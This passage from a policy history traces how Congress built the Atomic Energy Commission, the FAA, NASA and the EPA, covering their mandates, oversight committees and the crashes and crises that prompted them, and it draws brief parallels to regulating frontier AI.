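In principle the commission could also license private uses of atomic energy, after reporting to Congress on each kind of use and waiting 90 days while Congress was in session. But the act barred licenses for any activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product. A uranium-fueled reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so no power company could own one.

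Congress restricted atomic information more broadly than ordinary military secrets. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. The data were secret even if no official had classified them, and the rule covered private researchers' discoveries as well as government files. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had to investigate people before they received access. Congress also prohibited exchanging information on industrial uses with other countries until it was satisfied that international safeguards worked, which shut out Britain, a partner in the wartime program.

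The commission could also set safety standards, and violating them was a crime. In 1946, though, they would apply mostly to the commission's own contractors.

### One committee for everything atomic

Congress also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. Congress set no such limit for the commission itself. Every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy went to the committee, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed".

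The Congressional Research Service calls the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could report legislation. The committee avoided the usual rivalry between committees by writing a single text and sending it to both chambers with identical reports. If the chambers passed different versions, its members formed the conference committee. Only four of the annual authorization bills from 1958 to 1977 needed a conference.

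The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy averaged about 20 staff, more than its rivals, when the general limit for a standing committee in 1946 was four professionals and six clerks. Members did not have to give up another committee seat to join, so few left and many became experts.

The greatest advantage of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was secret information that other committees could not get. Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after joining the Joint Committee in 1971.

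The committee gained most of this power after 1946. It was fairly passive until late 1949, when it began pressing the AEC to expand its programs. In 1951 Congress began requiring the commission to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait before acting on them, starting with exchanges of secret data with other countries. In 1954 Congress required the Defense Department to keep the committee informed, as the AEC already had to. Senators on the committee also used confirmation hearings to get promises from nominees. Before they approved John McCone as AEC chairman in 1958, he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the commission.

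A single oversight committee had advantages for an agency whose work was technical and mostly secret. Its members understood the subject, and the commission did not have to satisfy competing chairmen. But the members also shared a strong commitment to developing nuclear energy, and almost nobody else in Congress knew enough to challenge them. The main exception was the House Appropriations Committee, which controlled funding and often clashed with the Joint Committee. Craig Hosmer of California, a member of the Joint Committee, complained in 1960 that it was no longer clear which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission.

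### The 1954 act and the dual mandate

Congress wrote in the opening section of the 1946 act that any law on the subject would need revision, and it replaced the act eight years later. The country did not urgently need nuclear electricity. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) attribute the change mostly to fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian reactors first and gain prestige and allies from them. President Dwight Eisenhower also wanted to show that the technology behind the hydrogen bomb could do some good. Companies told the Joint Committee in 1953 that they could not develop reactors without access to secret data.

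The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under license and gave them access to much of the data. The government still owned the fuel and lent it to the companies. Congress told the AEC to encourage wide participation in peaceful atomic energy and to write rules protecting the public from radiation. The commission thus had a dual mandate to promote the industry and regulate its safety. It also continued to make nuclear weapons.

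The AEC had helped develop atomic energy and set safety standards since 1946, but now it also had to attract private investors and refuse them permission when their plants looked unsafe. In 1955 it offered companies free research in its national laboratories and said it would waive its charges for the use of fuel for seven years. By August five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for plants. The Joint Committee's Democrats thought this was too slow. In 1956 two of them proposed that the government build six reactors itself, but their bill narrowly failed.

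Licensing had two stages. A company first submitted a safety analysis and received a construction permit if the AEC had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not put the public at undue risk. Once the plant was built, the AEC checked it again before allowing the company to load fuel and operate. The AEC did not require final technical data at the first stage, because designs were changing quickly and nobody had much experience with power reactors. Construction could therefore begin before engineers had answered every safety question, and the company had already spent most of the money by the time the AEC made its final decision.

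Commissioners knew that a serious accident could ruin the industry, which gave them a reason to care about safety. They also worried about strict rules. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

The AEC's duties to promote and regulate nuclear power soon conflicted. In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie. The AEC's outside safety advisers had reservations, but the commission issued the permit. The Joint Committee objected fiercely, despite its enthusiasm for nuclear power. Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC gradually lost public trust on safety because it favored its military and promotional work, and Congress abolished it in 1974.

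### How much depended on the monopoly

The government's monopoly made the 1946 law much easier to pass and administer. Congress faced no established industry like the food and drug companies that had delayed the 1938 act. Nearly everything Congress placed under the commission already belonged to the government, so the act mostly transferred property from one federal body to another.

Business did resist on patents, where it hoped for future profits. Byron Miller, who helped write the law, later praised Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado for defending the strict Senate version in conference. According to Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, Miller thought that version served the public interest in a field developed "entirely at taxpayers' expense". That argument would have been far weaker against companies that had paid for their own research.

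Ownership also took the place of much ordinary regulation. The commission could write safety, inspection and secrecy requirements into its contracts, and it controlled the material needed to make a bomb. It did not need a large system for judging private applications until 1954, when it had to set up a regulatory staff and write licensing rules almost from nothing. Congress would have to start with such a system for frontier AI, because private companies build and own it.

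Other parts of the design could work with a private industry as well as with a government monopoly: a commission with staggered terms, a military committee with a right of appeal, and one congressional committee with a duty to stay informed. The Joint Committee gained power after 1954. But its power over the rest of Congress depended on secrecy, and that power weakened in the 1970s as commercial reactors spread and other members began asking about their safety. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

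## The FAA and NASA, 1958

Congress created two agencies concerned with flight in the summer of 1958. The National Aeronautics and Space Act, which President Dwight Eisenhower signed on July 29, established the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) to build and fly spacecraft for the government. Congress passed it after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. The Federal Aviation Act, signed on August 23, followed a series of midair collisions. It established the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), mainly to control and regulate aircraft that other people flew.

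### Divided control of the airspace

Congress had regulated civil aviation since 1926, but by the 1950s several bodies shared the work. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), a five-member independent commission, controlled airline routes and fares, wrote the safety rules and investigated accidents. The Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), a bureau of the Commerce Department, enforced the rules, certified pilots and aircraft, and ran civilian air traffic control. The Air Force, Army and Navy directed their own aircraft, often in the same airspace.

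An Air Coordinating Committee, with members from the departments involved, tried to settle their disputes. Elwood "Pete" Quesada, the retired general who became the FAA's first head, called it "the most unsuccessful, abortive conglomerate of conflicting interest", according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*.

*FAA's Silver Anniversary* (Milner and Garonzik, 1983) describes a long quarrel over the radio equipment that told pilots how far they were from a beacon. The CAA had committed itself to one type, which had become the world standard. The Navy developed another for aircraft carriers, and the Air Force adopted it. A joint board was supposed to produce a common system, but it deadlocked.

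The CAA was also short of money. Its plan to modernize the airways stalled during the Korean War, and the Commerce Department then cut its budget. In 1955 it had the same number of staff as in 1947, although airline passenger traffic had doubled since 1949. At the end of 1952 its only long-range radar was on loan from the military. Away from airports, pilots radioed their altitude and speed as they passed checkpoints, and controllers calculated where each plane should be. Controllers could not locate a plane to within five miles, so they kept planes at the same altitude at least ten minutes apart.

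Controllers kept aircraft apart only when they were flying under instrument flight rules in controlled airspace. Everywhere else, and in clear weather generally, pilots had to watch for other aircraft and avoid them. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* counts 80 midair collisions in the United States from 1950 through 1955. None involved two large airliners, and few people outside aviation noticed them.

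In January 1955 a small airliner and a company plane collided over Cincinnati, killing 15 people. That year the White House asked William Barclay Harding, an investment banker, to study the country's aviation needs. His group reported that the airspace was overcrowded and recommended that someone of national reputation draw up a plan. In February 1956 Eisenhower gave the job to Edward Curtis, a retired general who had served under him in the war.

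### The Grand Canyon collision and the Curtis report

On the morning of June 30, 1956, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 left Los Angeles three minutes apart. Their routes crossed near the Grand Canyon, but controllers had assigned TWA to 19,000 feet and United to 21,000. The TWA captain asked to climb to 21,000 feet, and a controller refused because the United plane would be there. The captain then asked to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds, which turned out to be 21,000 feet. The controller agreed and told him about the United flight. The new clearance put the captain under visual flight rules, which made him responsible for avoiding other aircraft.

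Nobody told the United crew about the other plane. About 18 minutes before the collision, a controller in Salt Lake City had reports showing both planes at 21,000 feet and due to cross the same line on the map at 10:31. He warned neither crew, and the rules did not require him to, because both planes were in uncontrolled airspace. All 128 people aboard the two planes died, more than in any earlier civil air disaster.

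The CAB found that the pilots had not seen each other in time, but it could not determine why. The possible reasons it listed were clouds, the limits of cockpit windows and human eyesight, crews showing passengers the canyon, and a shortage of controllers and equipment. No one on the ground was responsible for keeping these planes apart, and the Eno Center for Transportation concludes that better traffic control would almost certainly have prevented the collision.

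Congress first responded to the crash with money. Within weeks, CAA officials persuaded the Senate Appropriations Committee to pay for 82 long-range radars. Milner and Garonzik report that before the crash, the Commerce Secretary had thought $5 million was enough for modernization. The amount more than tripled the next year and reached 25 times the original figure the year after. The military and the CAA also settled their quarrel over beacons in August 1956 by combining parts of both systems.

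Reorganization took longer. In April 1957 Curtis sent Eisenhower an interim report with a draft bill for an Airways Modernization Board, a temporary agency that would develop and test a traffic control system for both civil and military aircraft. The Cabinet approved the draft within two days, and Eisenhower signed a nearly identical bill on August 14. Congress set the board to expire in 1960 and asked for a plan for a permanent, independent aviation authority by January 15, 1959.

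Curtis had delivered his final report that May. He wrote that, apart from radar around major airports, the country still used much the same system it had designed two decades earlier for the DC-3, an airliner that cruised at about 160 miles per hour. Jet airliners were about to enter service, and he expected yearly takeoffs and landings to rise from 65 million in 1956 to 115 million in 1975. He wanted a single independent agency to run traffic control, write the safety rules and investigate accidents.

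### Two collisions with military jets

On April 21, 1958, an Air Force F-100 fighter dived into a United DC-7 flying along an airway near Las Vegas. The fighter's student pilot was practicing an instrument descent under a hood that blocked his view, while an instructor in the front seat watched for traffic. Time's *AIR AGE* reported that neither the CAA controllers handling the airliner nor the Air Force tower controllers handling the jet knew about the other plane. All 49 people on the two planes died. United's president blamed the government for "trying to solve a problem with divided authority and responsibility". The CAB later cited the high closing speed and the limits of human vision, and faulted the Air Force base and the CAA for not doing all they could about a known danger.

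On May 20 a Maryland Air National Guard training jet collided with a Capital Airlines Viscount near Brunswick, Maryland. Eleven people on the airliner and a passenger in the jet died. The jet's pilot parachuted to safety.

Senator Mike Monroney of Oklahoma, who chaired the Senate's aviation subcommittee, introduced a bill for a Federal Aviation Agency the next day with 33 co-sponsors. His subcommittee opened hearings the day after that (Senate Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, *Federal Aviation Agency Act*, 1958). The administration asked for two weeks to prepare. Quesada, who had succeeded Curtis as Eisenhower's aviation adviser, went through the Senate bill line by line. He wanted the new agency to answer to the President instead of Congress and to have a place for military officers.

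The Commerce and Defense Departments agreed to give up authority, and the Cabinet approved the plan on June 6. The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on July 14, and the House did so on August 4. The process from Monroney's bill to Eisenhower's signature took about three months, compared with five years for the 1938 drug law.

In his June *Special Message to the Congress*, Eisenhower (1958) wrote that he had intended to send his proposal early in the next session, until the Maryland collision showed that the matter could not wait. By his account, the collision brought the law forward by perhaps half a year. *Air Law*, a law review comment of the time, gives the accidents a larger role, saying it took "several major air tragedies" to get Congress's attention.

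Congress had asked for a plan before either of the 1958 collisions. But the modernization plan that the Truman administration adopted in 1949 had lost its funding within a few years. Without new deaths, the Defense Department might also have fought harder to keep its authority. The accidents made the law's passage faster and more certain, though Curtis had already settled most of its content.

### What the Federal Aviation Act merged

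Congress put a single Administrator in charge of the FAA instead of a commission. It kept the CAB as a separate body with a smaller job:

| Function | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Civil air traffic control | CAA | FAA |
| Certifying pilots and aircraft | CAA | FAA |
| Writing safety rules | CAB | FAA |
| Developing traffic control systems | Airways Modernization Board | FAA |
| Settling civil and military airspace disputes | Air Coordinating Committee | FAA |
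| Airline routes and fares | CAB | CAB |
| Determining the cause of accidents | CAB | CAB |

The most important change let the FAA Administrator assign airspace to military as well as civil aircraft. Under the new law (U.S. Congress, 1958), the armed forces could depart from his traffic rules only in a military emergency or from urgent military necessity, and they had to notify him first. They also had to notify him before building an airfield or a missile site. If he and the Defense Department disagreed about the site, either could appeal to the President. The same procedure applied to NASA's rocket sites.

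The FAA had less power over individual military pilots. It could fine a civilian up to $1,000 for breaking a safety rule, but it had to refer a complaint about a serviceman to his own department, which had 90 days to report what it had done.

The statute freed the Administrator from the decisions of any committee or board that a President had created by executive order, so the Air Coordinating Committee could no longer bind him. It did not protect him from removal, as CAB members were protected. Milner and Garonzik go further than the statute when they write that no one in the executive branch could overrule him on safety.

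Congress required the FAA Administrator to be a civilian at the time of nomination, and Quesada gave up his retired military status to take the job. Active officers could still serve on the FAA's staff, but their services could not give them orders about their work there. This arrangement went further than the Atomic Energy Act, which had given the armed forces a liaison committee outside the commission.

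The FAA also had a dual mandate, much like the one Congress had given the Atomic Energy Commission four years earlier. It had to make flying safe and to "encourage and foster the development of civil aeronautics". Some of its work served both purposes. New radars, for example, prevented collisions and let more planes fly. Other decisions, such as grounding an airliner or requiring expensive equipment, put safety in conflict with the industry's growth.

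Congress revisited the FAA's mandate in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people. It passed a section called "Elimination of dual mandate", which put more weight on safety but changed the wording only modestly. The current U.S. Code's *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce* still requires the Administrator to encourage both the development of civil aeronautics and air safety.

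The FAA began work on December 31, 1958, two months after the first American jet airliner service to Europe. By January 1961 it had 40,000 employees, 41 long-range radars and 35 traffic control centers. Congress had begun paying for radars in 1956, so much of this would probably have come without a new agency. Unified control over the military would have been harder to achieve under the old arrangement, as years of deadlock over beacons had shown.

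Paying for the system remained a problem. Eisenhower asked Congress in three successive budgets to raise fuel taxes so that airway users would cover more of the cost, and Congress ignored him each time. The last request would have raised $108 million a year, compared with $373 million for the FAA's operations alone. Congress did not set up a trust fund with dedicated aviation taxes until 1970.

### Separating investigators from regulators

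An agency that runs air traffic control has a reason to avoid blaming itself for a crash. Congress had faced this problem after a 1935 airliner crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Commerce Department, which ran the radio aids for pilots, investigated and put much of the blame on the airline. A Senate committee under Royal Copeland, the sponsor of the food and drug bill, criticized the department's own equipment and management. In 1938 Congress gave accident investigation to a separate Air Safety Board, but President Franklin Roosevelt abolished the board by reorganization plan two years later and moved its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB).

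In 1957 Curtis proposed moving accident investigation again, this time to the agency that would run the airways. In a message of June 1958, Eisenhower proposed a compromise in which FAA inspectors would gather the facts, because they had the expertise and could use the findings quickly, and the CAB would review the evidence and name the probable cause. Congress left both investigation and the finding of cause with the CAB but let the FAA take part. For accidents that raised serious questions of public safety, the CAB could set up a special three-member board with two members from outside the government.

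The Federal Aviation Act made the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) a more credible investigator by taking away its power to write safety rules. The board had investigated the 1956 Grand Canyon collision, which happened under rules it had written. Its report acknowledged the limits of "see and avoid" but said the practice would have to continue until technology improved, and made no recommendations.

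In December 1960, a United DC-8 and a TWA Super Constellation collided over New York City, killing all 128 people aboard and eight on the ground in Brooklyn. The CAB found that the United plane had flown past the limit controllers had set for it. The FAA then required pilots to report failures of navigation and radio equipment and set a speed limit for planes approaching airports.

In October 1966 Congress created the Department of Transportation. The FAA moved into it on April 1, 1967 and became the Federal Aviation Administration, losing the independent status it had held for eight years. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took over accident investigation from the CAB and also covered other forms of transport. (The CAB continued to regulate fares and routes until Congress deregulated the airlines, and it closed at the end of 1984.)

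Congress told the NTSB to make its decisions independently of the Secretary of Transportation, but housed it in his department. The board therefore depended for administrative support on a department whose programs it might have to criticize. The NTSB's *Midair Collision Near Milwaukee, Wisconsin* (1969) carries the department's name below the board's on its title page. In 1974 Congress made the board fully independent, declaring in the statute that no agency could do the board's work properly unless it was totally separate from every other agency.

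The NTSB has five members and no power to regulate. It investigates, publishes a probable cause and recommends changes. The Transportation Department must answer a recommendation within 90 days, but it may refuse to act. The board benefits from having no rules or approvals of its own to defend, but its lack of power also lets the FAA take years to act on a recommendation, or reject it because of the cost to airlines.

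### Sputnik and the choice of a civilian agency

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957, and followed it a month later with a heavier one carrying a dog. Neither satellite hurt anyone in the United States, but a rocket that could put such a weight into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Most Americans had assumed their country was ahead. The United States first tried to launch a satellite in December, but the rocket exploded on its launch pad.

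Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, opened hearings on November 25 in a subcommittee of the Armed Services Committee. An aide had advised him that the issue could damage the Republicans and help make him President. Over two months the subcommittee questioned scientists, officers and company executives, including Vannevar Bush, who had led wartime research, and Wernher von Braun, the Army's chief rocket engineer. Most of its recommendations dealt with missiles and defense, and fewer with space exploration.

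Von Braun's team launched the first American satellite on January 31, 1958, before Congress had a bill to consider, but the political pressure continued. In February the Senate created a special committee on space, much as it had for atomic energy in 1945, and made Johnson its chairman. The House set up a select committee in March. Both chambers thus avoided a long fight over which existing committee should handle the subject.

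Several agencies were candidates to run the space program. The Defense Department had nearly all the rockets, and in February it formed the Advanced Research Projects Agency to manage its space work. Some members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy favored the Atomic Energy Commission. Eisenhower at first leaned toward the Defense Department because he did not want to pay for two sets of rockets. His science adviser, James Killian, and Vice President Richard Nixon argued for a civilian agency, and in March Eisenhower agreed.

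In his *Special Message to the Congress Relative to Space Science and Exploration* of April 2, Eisenhower (1958) gave his reasons for a civilian space program. Space exploration would add to scientific knowledge, scientists at home and abroad would cooperate more readily with civilians, and a civilian program would show that the country wanted to use space peacefully. National prestige was among the four reasons his science advisers gave for having a space program. Eisenhower, a retired general, proposed civilian control from the start, whereas scientists had needed to fight for civilian control of atomic energy.

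Congress kept the main features of Eisenhower's plan. The *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (NASA, 1958) put NASA in charge of the government's space activities, except those for weapons, military operations and national defense. The President would decide disputed cases. Eisenhower had asked for an advisory board, but Johnson wanted a stronger body to set policy, and they settled on a National Aeronautics and Space Council chaired by the President. A liaison committee connected NASA with the armed forces, and either side could appeal to the President, whereas under the 1946 atomic energy law only the military could.

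### Building NASA from an older agency

Eisenhower could build on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which already researched flight for the government. Congress had created it in 1915, when the United States had fallen behind Europe in aviation. By 1958 it had about 8,000 employees and major laboratories in Virginia, California and Ohio. Its engineers tested wing shapes, engines and materials, and published results that aircraft companies and the armed forces used. They had also begun research on flight outside the atmosphere.

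According to NASA, the White House thought NACA was too small to run a space program alone. NACA also had far more experience with research than with managing large projects. The Space Act therefore abolished NACA and gave the President four years to transfer related work from other agencies to NASA. NASA took over all of NACA's money, records, laboratories and staff, except the members of its governing committee. The President used his transfer power to bring in the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California in December 1958 and von Braun's rocket team in 1960.

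NASA opened on October 1, 1958, nine weeks after Eisenhower signed the act. T. Keith Glennan, a university president, became Administrator, and Hugh Dryden, who had run NACA's research, became his deputy. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the National Aeronautics and Space Act*, Eisenhower (1958) called NACA the "nucleus" of the new agency and compared NASA's creation with that of NACA, which was also a response to foreign progress.

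Congress gave NASA unusual freedom to recruit, letting it hire up to 260 scientists, engineers and administrators outside the normal civil service pay rules, at up to $19,000 a year, or $21,000 in ten cases. The FAA was a much larger organization, but its comparable exceptions covered ten senior posts and 15 scientific ones. Lawmakers evidently thought NASA had more need than the FAA to compete with industry for engineers.

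### How far the contrast holds

Congress directed NASA to "plan, direct, and conduct" activities in space. NASA could make rules for its own operations, but it had no authority to license or inspect anyone else's rockets. The FAA, by contrast, could forbid a pilot to fly or keep an aircraft design out of service. Congress created the FAA in 1958 as a regulator because it feared accidents, while it created NASA that year to develop space technology so that the United States would not fall behind the Soviet Union.

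The contrast between the two agencies was less sharp in practice. The FAA regulated airlines, but it also built radars, ran control towers and developed new equipment. The collisions had exposed failures in the government's own traffic control as much as in private flying. Most of the FAA's regulatory powers already existed and were transferred to it. Jet airliners also gave Congress a commercial reason to modernize the airways, apart from the fear of accidents.

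Sputnik hurt national pride and also made people afraid of Soviet missiles. Much of Johnson's hearings dealt with that danger. Congress and Eisenhower responded mainly by funding American missiles and giving the Defense Department new authority. They did not need a domestic regulator, because no American company was causing the danger.

Whether Congress regulates a new technology probably depends more on who operates it than on the kind of fear behind the law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 was also a response to foreign competition, but it let private companies own reactors, so Congress had to provide for licensing. In 1958 no private company was launching satellites, so Congress could respond to the same sort of worry by creating NASA, which only built and explored. Private companies already build frontier AI, so the 1954 law is the closer parallel for arguments about competition with China.

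The later regulation of private spaceflight supports this explanation. In 1984 Congress gave the Department of Transportation the power to license commercial launches, and in 1995 the department moved that work to the FAA, which Congress had created after airliner collisions. NASA became a customer for some of the private rockets.

NASA remained responsible for judging the safety of its own flights. When a fire killed three astronauts during a test in 1967, NASA's Administrator appointed the board that investigated it. After the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, President Ronald Reagan appointed an outside commission, which found that NASA managers had known for years that the shuttle's seals were faulty and had kept flying.

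## The Environmental Protection Agency, 1970

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened on December 2, 1970, without a founding statute. President Richard Nixon created it through a reorganization plan, which took effect because neither chamber of Congress voted it down. Congress added most of the agency's regulatory powers later, in separate laws on air, water, pesticides and waste.

### How pollution became a national issue

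Rachel Carson, a marine biologist, published *Silent Spring* in September 1962. She argued that DDT and other pesticides were killing birds and fish and building up in human bodies. At the time, the Agriculture Department both registered pesticides for sale and helped farmers grow more. Until 1964, a manufacturer could sell a pesticide even after the department had refused to register it. Writing in the EPA's journal in 1985, Jack Lewis described the EPA as a product of Carson's influence.

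Two accidents in 1969 made pollution more visible to the public. On January 28, a Union Oil well blew out six miles off Santa Barbara, California, and leaked roughly three million gallons of oil over the following weeks. The Interior Department, which collected revenue from offshore leases and regulated the drilling, had let the company use less protective casing than its rules normally required. On June 22, an oil slick on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire and damaged two railroad bridges.

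The Santa Barbara spill was the largest in American waters up to that time, but the Cuyahoga River had burned about a dozen times since 1868. A fire in 1912 killed five people, and one in 1952 did more than $1 million in damage, compared with about $50,000 in 1969. The 1969 fire lasted less than half an hour, and Cleveland's newspapers gave it little space. Time magazine's coverage that August used a photograph of the 1952 fire. In November 1968, Cleveland's voters had approved a $100 million bond issue to clean up the river.

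Earlier, deadlier pollution had led to much weaker laws. Smog trapped over Donora, Pennsylvania, killed 20 people in October 1948, but Congress did not pass its first air pollution act until 1955, and that act mainly funded research.

Public attention to pollution changed much faster than pollution itself between 1965 and 1970. When Gallup asked Americans in 1965 which three national problems the government should work on, 17 percent chose air and water pollution. In 1970, 53 percent did. It is unclear from the polls how much of the increase came from the 1969 accidents, because concern had been growing since *Silent Spring*.

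Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in December 1969, and Nixon signed it on January 1, 1970. The act made federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and it created a Council on Environmental Quality to advise the President. It did not limit what a company could release into the air or water.

Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin thought of Earth Day in 1969, after visiting Santa Barbara. He hoped to "infuse the student anti-war energy into the environmental cause", according to a recollection that the Federal Highway Administration reproduces. Organizers estimated that 20 million people took part on April 22, 1970.

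### Why the Ash Council wanted a separate agency

Nixon had first responded with a cabinet committee on the environment, which critics dismissed as ceremonial. According to EPA's *The Guardian*, an official history, his Domestic Council then gave the problem to Roy Ash in November 1969. Ash had founded the conglomerate Litton Industries and led the President's Advisory Council on Executive Organization, a group of mostly business executives studying how to reorganize the government.

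The Ash Council (1970) sent Nixon its memo on pollution on April 29, a week after Earth Day. The council argued from trends, such as a sevenfold increase it expected in waste from the industries that used the most water. It did not cite the Santa Barbara oil spill or the Cuyahoga River fire of 1969.

Critics mainly complained that the government divided pollution into air, water and land, although pollutants moved between them. A factory that cleaned its smoke might produce solid waste, which could contaminate a river. Pesticides and radiation appeared in all three, and several departments each controlled part of the response.

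The council considered three other arrangements:

- A Department of Natural Resources and Environment would have combined pollution control with energy development, water projects, parks and public land. The council thought that such a department would favor resource development. It would also have to set standards for other departments, which might doubt its fairness.
- A new bureau in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) could have used that department's medical expertise. The council expected the same problem there, with health taking priority over other interests.
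- A small body that only set standards would have disrupted the existing departments least. But the council thought it would lack the staff and money to make anyone follow the standards.

The council concluded that an agency setting standards also needed to do research, monitor pollution, offer incentives and take violators to court.

The large department had other disadvantages that the council did not mention in its memo. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, whom many expected to run against Nixon in 1972, had already proposed an independent pollution agency. Officials warned that Nixon would look worse than Muskie if he put pollution control in a department where it had to compete with powerful opposing interests. A new department would also have needed an act of Congress, because in 1964 Congress had barred Presidents from creating departments by reorganization plan. Nixon asked for a Department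 of Natural Resources in 1971, without the pollution programs, but Congress never created it.

### What Reorganization Plan No. 3 moved

Nixon sent the plan to Congress on July 9, 1970. In his message, which EPA later condensed in *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970* (1970), he adopted most of the council's reasoning, often in its own words. He admitted that he was breaking his own rule against new independent agencies. The council had also advised merging the Council on Environmental Quality into the new agency, but Nixon kept that body as a separate adviser and moved only its authority to study ecological systems.

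The Ash Council had been split over whether the new agency should include the government's weather and ocean survey service, which had about 9,000 employees, more than all the pollution programs together. Its members agreed that the choice was mainly political, since including the service would make the agency larger and more visible. Nixon put the service in a new National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in the Commerce Department, under a second plan that he submitted the same day as the EPA plan.

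The staff figures below are the Ash Council's for 1970:

| Moved to the EPA | From | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Water pollution standards, enforcement and sewage-plant grants | Interior | 2,290 |
| Air pollution research, monitoring and review of state standards | HEW | 1,020 |
| Solid waste, drinking water and part of radiological health | HEW | Part of a unit of 1,865 |
| Registration of pesticides for sale | Agriculture | 286 |
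| Limits on pesticide residue in food, and related research | Food and Drug Administration, in HEW | 82 |
| Limits on radiation in the general environment | Atomic Energy Commission | 20 |

The plan also transferred some pesticide studies from Interior and all the functions of the Federal Radiation Council, which had advised the President on exposure limits. The Ash Council expected an agency of about 6,000 people with a budget of $821 million.

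The plan shows how a President could create a regulator without writing any regulatory law. It established an Administrator, a deputy and up to five assistant administrators, all subject to Senate confirmation. It transferred to the Administrator "all functions vested by law" in particular officials, including the Secretary of the Interior's duties under the Federal Water Pollution Control Act. The transfer included existing authority to issue regulations but added no new powers.

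Under the law that gave Nixon this authority, a plan took effect after 60 days of continuous session unless the House or the Senate passed a resolution against it, so opponents rather than supporters had to win a vote. Congress could not amend the plan, and committee chairs could not stop it by refusing to act. Nor did they have to give up jurisdiction, since the plan only moved offices within the executive branch.

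Neither chamber rejected the plan. The plan included an extra 60-day delay, so the EPA opened in December, after the ocean agency had started in October. The process took less than five months. William Ruckelshaus, an assistant attorney general, became the first Administrator. Within weeks he used the water law he had inherited to give Atlanta, Cleveland and Detroit six months to deal with their sewage or face legal action.

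### Where the EPA's powers came from

Nixon signed the Clean Air Act amendments on December 31, 1970, four weeks after the agency opened. Under the previous law, passed in 1967, federal officials had spent much of their time marking out air quality regions and reviewing the states' standards. The new law required the Administrator to set national limits for common pollutants, strict enough to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". States had to submit plans for meeting those limits, and the Administrator could replace an inadequate plan with his own.

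Congress also wrote deadlines into the act. The agency had 30 days to propose its first national standards. Carmakers had to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90 percent in their 1975 models, although they did not yet know how. Citizens could sue the Administrator if he failed to do something the act required.

Muskie's rivalry with Nixon helps explain how strict the law was. In May 1970 a group working for the consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused Muskie of going easy on industry, and he responded with a much tougher bill, which the Senate passed 73 to 0. Without the reorganization, the duties the bill created would presumably have gone to the Secretary of HEW, who ran the air program. The reorganization gave them instead to an official who had no other mission to protect.

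Congress later gave the agency more powers. In October 1972 it overrode Nixon's veto of a bill requiring factories and cities to get permits before discharging waste into rivers. It strengthened pesticide regulation the same month, and by 1976 it had also passed laws on drinking water, hazardous waste and toxic chemicals.

The case of DDT suggests that moving an existing power to a new agency could change how it was used. The Agriculture Department had canceled some uses of the pesticide by 1970 but left many others in place. In June 1972 Ruckelshaus canceled nearly all the rest under the same basic law, overruling a hearing examiner who had found the remaining uses acceptable. Litigation also contributed, since environmental groups had sued and a federal appeals court had ordered the agency in January 1971 to start cancellation proceedings.

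### The costs of assembling an agency from parts

*The Guardian*'s chapter *An Agency For The Environment* lists three departments, three bureaus and three administrations among the sources of the new agency. Their employees were used to different kinds of work. Many air pollution officials came from the Public Health Service and thought of themselves as scientists and advisers to the states. The water staff had spent years giving cities money for sewage plants. The staff who registered pesticides came from a department that served farmers. Ruckelshaus, a former prosecutor, wanted all of them to enforce the law. He also had to merge their offices while Congress was giving them new deadlines, a job he compared to having an appendectomy while running a 100-yard dash.

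The Ash Council had warned against organizing the agency around air, water and land, because that would preserve the division the agency was supposed to end. It recommended departments for research, monitoring, standards and enforcement. Ruckelshaus centralized research and enforcement in 1971 but left separate program offices for air, water and other kinds of pollution. The EPA still has a version of that structure.

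The EPA worked under separate statutes, each with its own deadlines, supporters in Congress and test for how strict a rule should be. The Clean Air Act required the agency to base national air standards on health, while the pesticide law required it to weigh harm against benefits to farming. An Administrator could not shift effort from a small air problem to a large water problem if a court was enforcing the air deadline. Congress could have set common priorities in a single statute covering all the agency's work, but it would first have had to settle disputes among many committees.

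Pollution also continued to move from the area one program regulated into another's. In the 1990s, refiners added a chemical called MTBE to gasoline, largely to meet clean-air requirements, and it leaked from underground tanks and contaminated drinking water. The Ash Council had described much the same kind of problem.

Nixon wanted to avoid "organizational indigestion" from moving too much at once, so some responsibilities remained divided. The EPA set limits on pesticide residue in food, but the Food and Drug Administration enforced them. The EPA could limit radiation in the general environment, while the Atomic Energy Commission regulated the reactors that released it. When the two agencies disagreed about which of them could set limits for particular kinds of nuclear plant, White House budget director Roy Ash ruled for the commission in December 1973.

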